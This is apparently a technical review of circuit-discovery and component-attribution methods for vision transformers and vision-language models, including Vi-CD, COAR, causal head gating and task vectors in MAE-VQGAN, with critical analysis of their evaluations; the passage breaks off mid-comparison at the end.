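Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Influential Neuron Path in Vision Transformers*, used integrated gradients to look for one important feed-forward neuron in every layer. They began by scoring neurons individually. Each neuron's score was its value multiplied by its average gradient as that value rose from zero to normal in 20 steps. A supervised ViT-B/16 and a masked autoencoder (MAE) of the same size, both fine-tuned on ImageNet, gave almost opposite results: layers with many high-scoring neurons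 in one had few in the other. Wang and colleagues argued that individual scores miss how information passes from layer to layer, so they designed a joint score:

joint score = sum of the neurons' values × average sum of their gradients

The activations of all the chosen neurons increase from zero together. The search picks the first-layer neuron with the highest score, then the second-layer neuron that raises the joint score most, and so on to the last layer.

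The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when each path's neurons were set to zero or doubled. For comparison, it includes two other ways of choosing one neuron per layer. "Influence pattern" is an earlier method that uses integrated gradients from the input.

| Model | Remove neuron path | Remove influence pattern | Remove most active neurons | Double neuron path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
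| ViT-B/16 | −2.40 | −0.50 | +0.07 | +2.04 |
| ViT-B/32 | −3.81 | −1.24 | −0.15 | +3.06 |
| ViT-L/32 | −5.28 | −1.41 | +0.16 | +5.02 |
| MAE-B/16 | −26.50 | −15.67 | −2.80 | +7.28 |

Removing 12 of ViT-B/16's 36,864 hidden neurons lowered accuracy by 2.4 points, and removing 12 from the masked autoencoder lowered it by more than 25 points. The method clearly finds neurons that matter. The gains from doubling are less impressive, because the search selects neurons that support the right answer, which is only possible when the image's correct label is already known.

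The joint score is hard to interpret because it multiplies each neuron's value by the other neurons' gradients as well as its own. Suppose two neurons have values of 1 and 10 and average gradients of 0.05 and 0. Fading both to zero lowers the probability of the correct class by 0.05, all of it due to the first neuron. The joint score is (1 + 10) × (0.05 + 0) = 0.55, eleven times the actual change, because it includes the value of the second neuron, which has no influence. This also explains how the average score for ViT-L/32 could reach 1.0086, although no probability can change by more than 1.

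In a further test, Wang and colleagues used 40 images to choose neurons for each class, then switched off all the other feed-forward neurons on the remaining 10. Keeping the five best neurons per layer gave an accuracy of 54.1%, compared with 53.2% for the five most active, a small advantage for a much more elaborate method. Both figures probably overstate how well the model recognised the images, because the experimenters chose which neurons to keep according to each image's correct class, which may have pushed the model towards that class.

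### Pruning connections one at a time

In April 2026, Żukowska and colleagues returned to exact patching with Automatic Visual Circuit Discovery (Vi-CD). The method selects connections, each of which carries one component's output to a later component's input. A head may matter for several classes, and selecting connections allows researchers to keep only those that matter for one class.

To limit the number of connections, Żukowska and colleagues gave all the heads in a layer one shared input. A model with 12 layers of 12 heads then has 2,041 possible connections. For each class, they took 128 correctly classified images and paired each with the version from which software had removed the object. The search works as follows:

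1. Start with every connection carrying its clean value.
2. Give one connection its value from the corrupted run.
3. If the target class's logit difference hardly suffers, leave that connection corrupted for good. Otherwise, restore it.
4. Move to the next connection, keeping all earlier removals in place.

Each class has its own threshold for what counts as "hardly". A connection that carries only information about the background has nearly the same value in both runs, so the search tends to discard it.

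The search can handle redundant connections because earlier removals stay in place. If two connections carry the same evidence, removing the first does no harm, but the search keeps the second because removing it too would destroy the evidence. A method that scores each connection with all the others intact may discard both or keep both.

### Ten times sparser

Żukowska and colleagues compared Vi-CD with EAP, EAP-IG and random removal on a supervised ViT-B and on OpenCLIP, using the same simplified set of connections for every method. On ViT-B, Vi-CD reached near-perfect accuracy while keeping fewer than 10% of the connections, or about 200. EAP-IG needed about ten times as many for similar accuracy, and using 3, 5 or 10 steps made little difference. Plain EAP did hardly better than random removal. On OpenCLIP, the gradient methods had low accuracy until they kept a much larger share of the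 connections.

EAP's near-random result fits the earlier finding that ordinary gradients select ViT neurons no better than chance. But Żukowska and colleagues did not test corrected gradients or RelP, so the benchmark does not show how Vi-CD compares with the strongest gradient methods.

Vi-CD also differs from EAP in measuring effects exactly and accounting for earlier removals. To separate these advantages, a third method would measure each connection's effect exactly by patching it with all the others intact, then keep the connections with the largest effects. If that method did as badly as EAP-IG, the tenfold gain would come from pruning in sequence, and better gradient estimates would not close the gap.

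### Would the zebra circuit call a horse a zebra?

The benchmark measures accuracy only on images of the target class, so a circuit that output "zebra" for every image would score 100% when zebra is the target class.

The patching procedure rules out the crudest version of this problem. Connections outside the circuit take their values from the photograph without the zebra, so if the circuit is empty, the model behaves exactly as it does on that photograph. Adding a connection whose value is the same with and without the zebra cannot change the answer. The circuit can therefore turn a wrong answer into "zebra" only if it includes values that depend on the zebra.

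That information could be as general as "there is a striped animal here" or even "there is an animal here". The pruning rule may favour such general information. A connection that carries evidence against "zebra" lowers the zebra score, so removing it does no harm on zebra images, but the full model may need it to recognise a horse. EAP, as first defined, ranks connections by the absolute size of their effects and would keep strong opposing connections. If the adapted version did the same, it would score lower on the accuracy measure for preserving part of the model's real behaviour.

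The appendices contain one test that involves other classes. Żukowska and colleagues merged the circuits of two classes in OpenCLIP and gave the merged circuit images of both. The classes came from Imagenette, which consists of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes such as church, golf ball and parachute. The model could choose among all 1,000 ImageNet labels, and they report that the merged circuits could tell the two classes apart without further training.

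This is useful evidence, because a merged circuit that always gave one answer would be right on only half of a balanced set. But the merged circuit contains connections selected for both classes, so the test does not show what the church circuit alone does with a picture of a golf ball. Telling a church from a golf ball is also much easier than telling a zebra from a horse. The test did not include merged circuits found by EAP-IG, so it does not show which method is better.

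A direct test would run the zebra circuit on photographs of horses, with the horse removed in the corrupted version, and count how often the model predicts "zebra". Without that count, the benchmark shows that about 200 connections are enough to recognise members of a class, but not that they can also reject everything else.

The circuits depend on the class to some extent. The circuits for two breeds of corgi share many more connections with each other than with the circuit for a revolver, which is most similar to the circuits for rifles. This makes a single circuit for "any object" unlikely, but it is still unclear whether the circuits can separate similar classes.

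### Switching off a text attack

Żukowska and colleagues also tested whether the connections found by Vi-CD can be used to change the model's behaviour. They looked for circuits behind typographic attacks on OpenCLIP, using images with a superimposed word as the clean inputs and the same images without the word as the corrupted ones. For each component in a circuit, they calculated the average direction in which the word shifted that component's activations. They then subtracted this direction only from new activations that pointed the same way.

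With large superimposed text, the share of images that the model labelled with the written word fell from 39.1% to 2.8%. With many small words, it fell from 39.4% to 1.6%. The researchers had set the strength of the subtraction to cut successful attacks by 90%, so the low rates partly reflect that choice. In the test with large text, accuracy on ordinary images fell only from 57.0% to 55.8%, and accuracy on the attacked images rose from 34.7% to 50.0%. Suppressing text around the border reduced accuracy on ordinary images more, from 57.1% to 49.9%.

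Random connections reduced the attacks by a smaller amount and less consistently. Connections from outside the circuit reduced them only when the subtraction was strong enough to badly damage the model. These controls support the claim that the circuits contain the route by which written words affect the answer.

The controls were less clear-cut in a second experiment, which used captions with weapon words inserted. OpenCLIP wrongly retrieved these captions for 11.68% of harmless images. Subtracting directions along the assault rifle circuit lowered this to 5.15%, but using the same number of random connections also lowered it, to 9.09%, which is about 40% of the circuit's improvement.

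Neither experiment used connections selected by EAP-IG, so the results show that Vi-CD's circuits are useful, but not that they are more useful than circuits found by a method that needs less compute.

### Different runs, different circuits

When Żukowska and colleagues repeated the search for one class with other samples of 128 images, the circuits had overlaps of 0.6 to 0.8, where

overlap = connections in both circuits ÷ connections in either circuit

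For two circuits of 200 connections each, an overlap of 0.6 means they share 150, and 0.8 means they share about 178. Connections that start at attention heads varied most. Across the repeated searches, 34.5% of connections appeared in at least nine runs out of ten.

The researchers attribute the differences to redundancy in the model. This is plausible because the search keeps only one of two interchangeable connections, and a small change in the images could decide which. But circuits also became more consistent as the number of images rose from 8 to 128, so part of the variation probably comes from using too few images. A connection's absence from one circuit is therefore not good evidence that the model doesn't use it.

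### When exact patching is worth the cost

Vi-CD has to patch each connection at least once per image, which takes about 261,000 passes per class for 2,041 connections and 128 images. EAP needs 384 passes for the same images, and EAP-IG with ten steps needs about 2,800. Vi-CD therefore takes roughly 90 times as many passes as EAP-IG to produce a circuit with a tenth as many connections.

For a model of this size, the extra computation is usually manageable. At 1,000 images per second, the 261,000 runs for one class take less than five minutes, and all 1,000 ImageNet classes would take about three days. Someone who wants to explain or repair a few classes therefore has little reason to accept the errors of ordinary gradients. Neither does someone scoring whole heads, since there are far fewer heads than connections.

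One-by-one patching takes much longer when the units are smaller. ViT-B/16 has about 620 million possible connections between hidden neurons in different layers, and patching each of them on 128 images would take about two and a half years at the same speed. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) avoids some of this computation without using gradients. The method sets one neuron to zero and measures how much the neurons in the next layer change, which requires computing only that layer. This gives the exact effects on the next layer, but not how much those effects matter to the final answer.

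At that scale, gradients are most useful for narrowing down the candidates before exact patching. But a saturated component can score near zero and be excluded before it is patched. Researchers can check for this by patching a random sample of the excluded components. If some of them have large effects, the gradient-based filtering removed too much.

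## What if components matter only in combination?

Exact patching avoids the errors of gradients, but testing one head at a time still misjudges redundant and jointly required pairs. This table shows how much of the correct answer survives when each head in such a pair is on or off:

| Head A | Head B | Either head suffices | Both heads are necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 1 | 1 |
| on | off | 1 | 0 |
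| off | on | 1 | 0 |
| off | off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose removing two heads together has an effect of 1. Removing them one at a time gives each head a score of 0 if they are redundant and 1 if both are required, so their scores add up to 0 or 2 rather than 1.

### Fitting all four combinations

A linear model can use all four measurements instead of two:

predicted answer = *b* + *w*<sub>A</sub> (if A is on) + *w*<sub>B</sub> (if B is on)

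When all four combinations count equally, the best-fitting weight for a head is the average answer with that head on minus the average with it off. For head A this gives

- redundant pair: (1 + 1) ÷ 2 − (1 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5
- jointly required pair: (1 + 0) ÷ 2 − (0 + 0) ÷ 2 = 0.5

Head B gets the same weights. In both cases the two weights add up to 1, which is the effect of removing both heads.

The weights are fair, but they are also identical, so they don't show whether the heads are redundant or jointly required. A further calculation does:

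interaction = answer with both − answer with A alone − answer with B alone + answer with neither

This value is −1 for the redundant pair, +1 for the jointly required pair, and 0 for two heads whose effects simply add up. It comes from cooperative game theory, which measures each player's influence on a group's result. *Weighted Banzhaf power and interaction indexes through weighted approximations of games* (Marichal and Mathonet, 2010) gives its history.

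Measuring the interaction between every pair of heads is feasible in a small model. ViT-B/16's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs, so testing them all on 50 images takes about 520,000 runs, or less than nine minutes at 1,000 images per second. But if three heads can each do the same job, removing any two of them changes nothing, so testing pairs would miss them.

### How many components to remove at once

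With more than a few components, researchers can test only a random sample of combinations, and the share of components they choose to remove each time changes the scores. Marichal and Mathonet's formulas cover the case where each component is switched on or off at random, independently of the others. A component's fitted weight is then the average effect of switching it on, across random selections of the other components.

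When the two heads are redundant, head A makes a difference only if head B is off, so A's weight equals the probability that B is off. When both heads are required, A makes a difference only if B is on.

| Share removed | One of two redundant heads | One of three redundant heads | One of two jointly required heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.05 | 0.0025 | 0.95 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.25 |

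With 5% of components removed, the regression gives these heads almost the same scores as removing them one at a time. As the share removed approaches 100%, the regression becomes more like restoring one head in a model where everything else is off, which finds redundant heads but misses jointly required ones. A researcher could fit the regression at both a low and a high share and compare each head's weights. A weight that rises with the share suggests that the head is redundant, and one that falls suggests that it is required jointly with others.

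### Signs of redundancy in real models

Vision transformers can lose many of their parts and still work. In *Harnessing the Computation Redundancy in ViTs to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (2025), accuracy stayed high when the researchers randomly disabled 30% to 50% of the attention heads or of the hidden neurons in the feed-forward blocks. Some of the disabled parts may have had substitutes, but others may have been irrelevant to the test.

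*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* measured substitution more directly in models that answer questions about images. In Qwen-VL 7B, it tested 21 heads that favour answers from prior knowledge over what the picture shows. In 85.5% of the cases where removing all 21 changed the answer, no single head's removal was enough to change it. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was only 35.3%, and a single head accounted for 60.3% of the group's effect.

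These percentages overstate the redundancy because they count only changed answers. Removing a single head still lowered the logit margin of the prior-knowledge answer by 0.2 to 1.7 points. Many of these heads therefore make separate contributions that add up, and measuring the logit difference would detect each contribution individually.

Scores from single removals can also help identify a group of components to remove. *Not All Attention Heads Are What You Need* (2025) removed each of the 144 heads in a CLIP image encoder, one at a time, and tested how well the model matched images with captions. Removing one harmful head raised average recall by up to 1.2%, and removing all the individually harmful heads together raised it further. This procedure would miss two harmful heads that can stand in for each other, because removing either one alone would not improve recall.

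Searches that test components in sequence have trouble with combinations too. Redundancy needs no elaborate mechanism. A ReLU, a common activation function that turns negative numbers into zero, is enough:

output = 1 − ReLU(1 − *x* − *y*)

*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) built a one-layer transformer in which two heads supply the inputs to an OR gate, which outputs 1 if either or both inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. None of the three circuit-finding methods it tested identified both heads. One of these methods, ACDC, removes connections one at a time, as Vi-CD does.

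*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) describes the opposite failure in searches that start from the corrupted run and restore components. If two heads are jointly required, restoring the first changes nothing, so the search classifies it as irrelevant and leaves it restored. Restoring the second then brings back the answer, and the search attributes the whole effect to the second head. A circuit found by removal, as in Vi-CD, is therefore more likely to lack redundant components than jointly required ones.

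### COAR: a regression on random ablations

Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024), in *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, applied regression to a whole vision transformer. Their method is called COAR, for "component attribution via regression". In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, they treated every row of every weight matrix in the attention and feed-forward parts as a component, which gives 82,944 components. For each image, the method works as follows:

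1. Set a random 5% of the components (about 4,150) to zero.
2. Run the model and record the margin, which is the logit for the right class minus the highest logit for any wrong class.
3. Repeat this 200,000 times with new random selections. Each component is missing from about 10,000 of the runs.
4. Fit a linear regression that predicts the margin from which components were on. A component's weight is its score for that image.

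Shah and colleagues tested the scores by removing new random sets of components. They predicted each margin by adding up the weights of the components left on, then correlated these predictions with the actual margins.

They compared COAR with four other ways of scoring the components. Leave-one-out removes each component separately. Gradient-times-parameter estimates the same effect from a gradient, much as attribution patching does, though it concerns a change in weights instead of activations. Neuron conductance and internal influence are both based on integrated gradients. Shah and colleagues report these average correlations for ViT-B/16:

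| Method | 5% removed | 7.5% removed | 10% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| COAR | 0.76 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.39 |
| Gradient-times-parameter | 0.54 | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Neuron conductance | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Internal influence | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

When 5% of components are ablated, COAR's predictions explain about 58% of the variation and leave-one-out's explain about 42%, based on their squared correlations. COAR's lead in correlation grows as more components are ablated, even though Shah and colleagues fitted its weights only at 5%.

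The near-zero results for the last two methods are weaker evidence than they look, because Shah and colleagues adapted both methods from other uses and neither was designed to predict the effect of setting weights to zero. Their scores may be informative about something else.

### What the correlation test can detect

Larger redundant groups could explain why COAR does better than leave-one-out, even if a 5% share gives almost no credit to either of two redundant components. Suppose 100 neurons carry the same signal, and the model fails only when more than five of them are off. Turning off one neuron in the intact model does nothing, so leave-one-out would give each neuron a weight of 0. But when a random 5% of all components are off, that usually includes about five of the 100, and turning off one more may break the model. Marichal and Mathonet's formula gives each neuron a weight equal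 to the probability that exactly five of the other 99 are off, which is 0.18.

However, the test is a weak check on how methods handle redundant pairs. Removing 5% of components at random removes both members of a given pair in only 0.25% of runs, so a method that ignored the pair would score almost as well. Correlation also ignores scale, so a method that doubled every effect would get the same score. COAR is also fitted to the same kind of random removals that the test uses, while leave-one-out removes only one component at a time.

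Shah and colleagues chose to remove 5% of components partly to keep the model similar to the original. They found that removing 15% greatly reduced accuracy in ResNets but not in vision transformers, so they could have removed more from ViT-B/16, which would have given more credit to small redundant groups. In a ResNet-50, they compared weights fitted at 5% and at 10%, and each set best predicted the effects of removing a share close to the one used for fitting. The weights therefore describe a model with a particular share of its components removed.

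COAR needs 200,000 passes for one image, compared with 82,944 for leave-one-out. At 1,000 passes per second, that takes a little over three minutes. This is manageable for dozens of images, but ImageNet's 50,000 validation images would take almost four months. The additional computation is not the only reason COAR predicts better, since on a ResNet-50 it still beat leave-one-out with 20,000 passes, fewer than the 22,720 that leave-one-out requires.

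### Using the weights to repair CLIP

Shah and colleagues also used COAR to protect a CLIP ViT-B/16 from typographic attacks. They took a small set of images, with and without a superimposed word, and calculated for each component

score = (mean weight on attacked images − mean weight on clean images) ÷ standard error of the difference

A very negative score marks a component that does more harm, or less good, when the image contains the misleading word. Setting the 300 components with the most negative scores (0.4% of the total) to zero raised accuracy from 51% to 89% on new images with computer-generated attacks, and from 54% to 86% on photographs with real written labels. Accuracy on images without attacks did not fall.

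The edit carried over from artificial text to real labels, which is good evidence that the chosen components help CLIP read. Shah and colleagues did not make the same edit using leave-one-out scores, so the result does not show that regression chooses better components than leave-one-out does.

### Removing three-quarters of the heads

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Attention Heads for Image-to-Text Information Flow in Large Vision–Language Models*, adapted COAR to whole attention heads and removed far more of them at once. They asked ten vision-language models to name the main object in a photograph in one word. They studied heads in the language decoder that carry information from the image tokens to the text.

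To disable a head, Kim and colleagues replaced the keys and values it receives from the image with averages over 100 other images. When they disabled heads one at a time in LLaVA-1.5-7B, in 80% of cases no single head accounted for more than 5% of the logit. They suspected that other heads were compensating, so they ran the model 10,000 times for each image, each time with a random 75% of the heads disabled, and fitted a regression to the resulting logits. In LLaVA-1.5-7B, this left 256 of the 1,024 heads working in each run.

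The linear model fitted surprisingly well. On combinations it had not seen, it explained between 77% and 92% of the variation in the logit, depending on the model. Here are the results for one model from each family:

| Model | Variation explained | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 82% | 0.91 |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 83% | 0.91 |
| InternVL2.5-8B | 77% | 0.88 |
| Qwen2-VL-7B | 82% | 0.91 |

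The regression can fit well and still rank heads poorly, so Kim and colleagues tested the ranking in two ways. They started with every head disabled and switched heads on, highest-ranked first, until the logit regained 80% of its normal value. They also started with every head working and disabled the highest-ranked ones until the logit fell below 20% of that value. In both tests, the regression's ranking needed fewer heads than a random ranking or rankings based on removing each head alone or on attention to the image.

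Breaking the answer took many more heads than restoring it, and the difference was greater in larger models. Redundancy would produce this pattern, since a small set of heads can do the task but other heads can take over when that set is missing.

Kim and colleagues then repeated the ranking in LLaVA-1.5-7B, removing from 12.5% to 87.5% of the heads. When they removed more than 50%, both tests needed fewer heads, and the exact share made little difference. This fits the calculation for two redundant heads, whose weights rise with the share removed. The same calculation gives each of two jointly required heads a weight of 0.125 when 87.5% are removed, so if the task depended on many such pairs, the ranking should have become worse at the highest shares. Redundancy therefore seems to be a bigger problem than joint dependence when the task is naming an object.

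The weights also changed little when Kim and colleagues reworded the question. For each of the nine rewordings, the average cosine similarity between the old and new weights was at least 0.91. Photographs of the same kind of object tended to produce similar weights, even when the object's size and position differed.

The same regression can score image tokens instead of heads. Kim and colleagues tried this in LLaVA models, removing 75% of the image tokens at a time. Most of the important tokens lay on the main object, but only some of the object's tokens mattered, and a few background tokens did too. These results come from individual example images, not an average over many.

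Each image took about 0.8 hours on one graphics processor, or roughly 160 hours for 200 images. Studying an image encoder on its own should take much less computing time. ViT-B/16 has only 144 heads, so the regression would have 145 unknowns, and a few thousand runs per image might be enough. Neither study did this, since Shah and colleagues worked inside the vision transformer but removed only 5% of much smaller components, and Kim and colleagues removed 75% of the heads but worked in the decoder.

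### Learning a gate for each head

Another approach is to search directly for a set of components that works well together. Hojel and colleagues did this with a trial-and-error algorithm called REINFORCE. *Causal Head Gating* (Nam, Conklin and colleagues, 2025) uses gradients instead. It multiplies each head's output by a gate between 0 and 1, then adjusts all the gates together, with the model frozen, so that the model predicts the right text as well as possible.

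A gate near 1 could mean that the head is useful, or only that nothing pushed the gate down. Nam and colleagues therefore fit the gates twice from the same starting point, once with a slight pressure towards 1 and once with a slight pressure towards 0:

| Gate under pressure to open | Gate under pressure to close | Role of the head |
|---|---|---|
| high | high | helps the task |
| low | low | interferes with it |
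| high | low | irrelevant |

In a redundant pair, the pressure to close should shut one gate and leave the other open, and the starting values may decide which. A head can then look useful in one run and irrelevant in the next. Nam and colleagues fitted the gates ten times for each task in four Llama 3 language models, and counted the heads with a helpfulness score of at least 0.5:

| Task | Heads that helped in every run | Heads that helped in at least one run |
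|---|---|---|
| Syntax | 0.7–1.5% | 68–73% |
| Common sense | 3–19% | 57–75% |
| Mathematics | 18–38% | 74–81% |

They conclude that the models contain many overlapping sets of heads, each sufficient for the task. That may be right, but more runs also give each head more chances to count as helpful at least once. On average, about 26% of heads counted as helpful in a syntax run. If every run had chosen 26% of the heads at random, about 95% would have been chosen at least once in ten runs and almost none in all ten. The results are clearly more consistent than chance, but a single run doesn't reliably show which heads matter.

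Gating can also separate two abilities that a task combines. Nam and colleagues trained gates to keep one version of a task and disable another. In one test, they fitted the gates on five tasks and applied them to a different one, forming plurals. The model's accuracy fell from 98% to 92% when it worked from examples, and from 98% to zero when it followed a written instruction. A similar experiment on CLIP could try to keep object recognition and disable reading.

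### Does causal mediation miss most of the heads?

Nam and colleagues say that causal mediation selects few irrelevant heads but misses many relevant ones. In their view, gating finds more of the relevant heads but also includes more irrelevant ones.

Their experiment supports only part of this. In Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, they repeated the mediation procedure of Todd and colleagues on six tasks and selected heads that scored at least three standard deviations above the mean. They also applied mediation to puzzles about abstract patterns, such as ABA and ABB. In both cases, the selected heads had significantly higher gate scores than the rest. This agreement makes it less likely that the selected heads were irrelevant.

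It does not show how many heads mediation missed. A cut-off of three standard deviations selects few heads by design, and a lower one would have missed fewer. Nam and colleagues also gave each head its highest gate score from 10 or 20 runs, which biases the scores upward. If a head has a high gate score but a low mediation score, mediation may have missed it, or gating may have included it by mistake. Counting either error would require a model in which researchers already know the relevant heads.

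The mediation procedure restores one head at a time, so it is likely to miss heads that work only together. Gating adjusts all the heads at once, so it can keep them. However, Nam and colleagues tested only language models, and such heads may be more or less common in vision transformers.

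## How were task vectors found in a visual prompting model, and was the comparison with causal mediation fair?

In 2024, Hojel and colleagues searched for activations that work together in MAE-VQGAN, a visual prompting model with no language component. Nam and colleagues did the same in language models a year later. Hojel and colleagues compared their joint search directly with causal mediation, which patches positions one at a time. On segmentation, mediation scored 0.230 and the joint search 0.353. However, the mediation baseline used a fixed set size while the other methods could adjust theirs, so its lower score doesn't show that mediation fails on images.

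### A task posed as a picture

MAE-VQGAN, which Amir Bar and colleagues introduced in 2022, receives its instructions as part of the image. A user who wants a zebra segmented fills in three quarters of a grid:

| Photograph of a dog | Black-and-white mask of the dog |
|---|---|
| Photograph of a zebra | (blank) |

The grid is 224 pixels on a side, so each quarter holds 7 × 7 = 49 patches. A 24-layer encoder processes the three visible quarters and a class token. An eight-layer decoder receives the encoder's output and 49 placeholders, called mask tokens, for the blank quarter. For each blank patch, the model scores every entry in a codebook, a learned vocabulary of small image pieces. A separate network then turns the highest-scoring entries into pixels, as *PANICL* (2025) explains.

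Hojel and colleagues tested whether the model condenses the example into activations that could replace it. They ran the model on grids with one example each (one-shot prompts) and averaged every head's output at every token, separately for each task. Then they gave the model only the zebra, in its usual corner, and patched in the segmentation averages at some positions. A position is one head's output at one token or group of tokens. If the model then draws a mask, the averages have successfully replaced the example. Hojel and colleagues call such averages task vectors. Leaving out the example also reduces the computation in each run by 22.5%.

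The hard part is choosing which positions to patch. An activation averaged over many photographs contains little about this particular zebra, so patching it into the zebra's tokens removes information the model needs to draw the outline. Patching too many positions can therefore do as much harm as patching too few.

To reduce the number of positions to choose from, Hojel and colleagues sorted the tokens into three groups: the class token, the query's 49 patches and the blank quarter's 49 patches. The last group exists only in the decoder. With 16 heads per layer, the 24 encoder layers have 24 × 16 × 2 = 768 positions and the 8 decoder layers have 8 × 16 × 3 = 384, for a total of 1,152.

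### Learning which positions to patch

Each position has a switch that is on with some probability *p*, and the search adjusts these probabilities. They start at about 27%, so a random draw initially patches about 310 of the 1,152 positions. One step of the search works as follows:

1. For each of ten training images, draw 32 random settings of all the switches.
2. Run the model on the query alone, patching in the task's average wherever a switch is on. This takes 320 runs.
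3. Compare each output with the correct one and record the loss.
4. Adjust every probability so that settings with a low loss become more likely.

Ordinary gradients can't adjust the probabilities directly, because a switch is either on or off. REINFORCE, an algorithm from 1992, needs only the recorded losses. Its general formula multiplies each loss by the gradient of the log-probability of the settings that produced it. For a single switch this comes to

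gradient = average of loss × (switch − *p*)

where the switch is 1 when on and 0 when off, and *p* is the sigmoid of a learned number. The search moves that number in the opposite direction to the gradient.

Suppose the task needs two positions, A and B, and the loss is 0 if both are patched and 1 otherwise. If each switch is on half the time, the four settings contribute equally to A's gradient:

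| A | B | Loss | Loss × (A − 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | 0 | 0 |
| on | off | 1 | +0.5 |
| off | on | 1 | −0.5 |
| off | off | 1 | −0.5 |

The average is −0.125, so the search raises A's probability and, by symmetry, B's. Patching one position at a time would give both a score of zero, as it would any two positions that have an effect only when patched together.

The gradient can also be written as

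*p*(1 − *p*) × (average loss with the switch on − average loss with it off)

The difference in brackets is the same one that a regression on random ablations estimates. But the regression fixes the share of components removed, while REINFORCE keeps changing the probabilities as it learns.

The search ran for 600 steps, or 192,000 model runs. Every 50 steps, Hojel and colleagues evaluated the current probabilities on held-out images, and kept the best checkpoint. They then drew the final set of positions at random from the learned probabilities.

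The published loss has no penalty for selecting more positions. If patching a position makes no difference, its gradient is zero on average, so its probability of being selected drifts at random from the starting value of 27%, and some of these positions will end up in the final set. Patching the whole set may make the model perform the task, but a position's inclusion is weak evidence that its activation carries the task.

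### The results

Hojel and colleagues tested four tasks: segmenting the foreground, restoring photographs whose brightness they had halved, colouring greyscale photographs and filling in a black square. They used 1,000 pairs of prompts and queries from each of four splits of Pascal-5i. The segmentation score is the area where the predicted and true masks overlap, divided by the area that either covers. The other tasks use squared pixel error, so lower is better. These are the averages over the four splits:

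| Method | Segmentation (higher is better) | Low light | Colourisation | In-painting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot prompt, no patching | 0.338 | 0.685 | 0.618 | 0.550 |
| REINFORCE, a set for each task | 0.353 | 0.458 | 0.453 | 0.480 |
| REINFORCE, one set for all tasks | 0.325 | 0.492 | 0.502 | 0.558 |
| Greedy search, a set for each task | 0.320 | 0.600 | 0.555 | 0.580 |
| Greedy search, one set for all tasks | 0.323 | 0.515 | 0.568 | 0.605 |
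| Greedy search in random layers | 0.090 | 1.825 | 0.568 | 0.875 |
| Causal mediation, a set for each task | 0.230 | 0.825 | 0.895 | 1.750 |
| Causal mediation, one set for all tasks | 0.150 | 1.400 | 1.130 | 1.225 |
| Top-scoring positions | 0.150 | 4.875 | 4.250 | 3.900 |
| Random positions | 0.170 | 3.000 | 3.025 | 2.350 |

When one set of positions is used for all tasks, the averages patched into them still depend on the task. Hojel and colleagues report that this version of REINFORCE beat the one-shot prompt on every task except segmentation, but by their figures it was also slightly worse on in-painting.

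Greedy random search starts from each activation's variance ratio score, which is high when the activation differs between tasks but not within one. It takes the 17 layers with the highest total scores, tries 100 random sets of positions within them and keeps the best set. Then it goes through the layers in order, tests the effect of adding or removing each position and keeps the most helpful change in each layer. An abstract on the website of ECCV, where the work appeared, still describes ranking followed by greedy search as the main method, but the paper treats greedy search as a baseline.

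Patching only the positions with the highest variance ratios gave worse results than patching random positions on all four tasks. Hojel and colleagues suggest that the model also needs positions with other functions, such as encoding how the grid pairs inputs with outputs. This is plausible because a query without an example lacks both the task and the layout of the grid, and a successful set of patches may have to restore both. The search therefore locates whatever information the example supplied, some of which may be common to every task.

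Using an example from the wrong task would separate the effect of the layout from the effect of the task. If the grid showed a dog being colourised, and patching made the model segment the zebra, both runs would have the same layout and only the task would differ. This would be closer to the procedure of Todd and colleagues, whose uninformative prompts kept the format of the examples.

The table also has no row for the query alone, without any patches. Readers therefore can't calculate how much of the gap between no example and one example each method recovers, or tell whether patching random positions is worse than not patching at all.

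### Encoder, decoder and groups of tokens

Hojel and colleagues repeated the segmentation search with patches allowed only in the encoder or only in the decoder. Averaged over the four splits, the score was 0.125 with the encoder alone, 0.310 with the decoder alone and 0.325 with both. The 0.325 comes from a row labelled as task-specific, but in every split it equals the result for one set of patches shared by all tasks. The decoder alone reaches 88% of the headline score of 0.353.

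They conclude that task vectors are distributed through the encoder and the decoder. The evidence for the decoder is strong, but patching the encoder adds little once they have patched the decoder. The decoder also has an advantage, since only it contains the tokens that become the answer, and an encoder patch has to affect those tokens indirectly.

Greedy search averaged 0.188 in the encoder, compared with 0.125 for REINFORCE. REINFORCE therefore missed a better set of encoder positions, and its score understates what the encoder can contribute. Both experiments covered only segmentation.

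The size of the groups mattered more. This table compares REINFORCE with a switch for every head at every token, for every head in each group of tokens, and for every whole head:

| Unit with its own switch | Switches | Segmentation | Low light | Colourisation | In-painting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head at one token | 31,872 | 0.350 | 0.495 | 0.453 | 0.485 |
| Head in one group of tokens | 1,152 | 0.338 | 0.458 | 0.465 | 0.480 |
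| Whole head | 512 | 0.245 | 0.942 | 0.857 | 0.885 |

Patching whole heads gave the worst results on every task, although this search has the fewest switches. Each switch patches the averages into the class token, the query and the blank quarter together, so it can't add the task information to the blank quarter without also overwriting what the head computed about the zebra.

This is consistent with the advice to patch whole heads when the activations come from another photograph, because an average over 100 photographs has no arrangement to preserve.

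### Do task vectors beat the example?

Hojel and colleagues emphasise that their task vectors outperform the one-shot prompt on every task. For segmentation, this depends on which result they report. They describe their main method as using groups of tokens, but the headline row appears to use whichever unit scored better on each task, which is single tokens for segmentation and colourisation and groups for the other two. (Their text gives the opposite pairing, but the scores clearly support this one.) The headline segmentation score is 0.353, which is close to the single-token score of 0.350 but does not match it exactly. With groups, the segmentation score is 0.338, the same as with the one-shot prompt.

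Even the headline gain of 0.015 is only about half the standard deviation across splits, which is 0.028 for REINFORCE and 0.033 for the one-shot prompt. This comparison is a little harsh, because some splits are harder for both methods. Comparing the methods within each split removes that variation:

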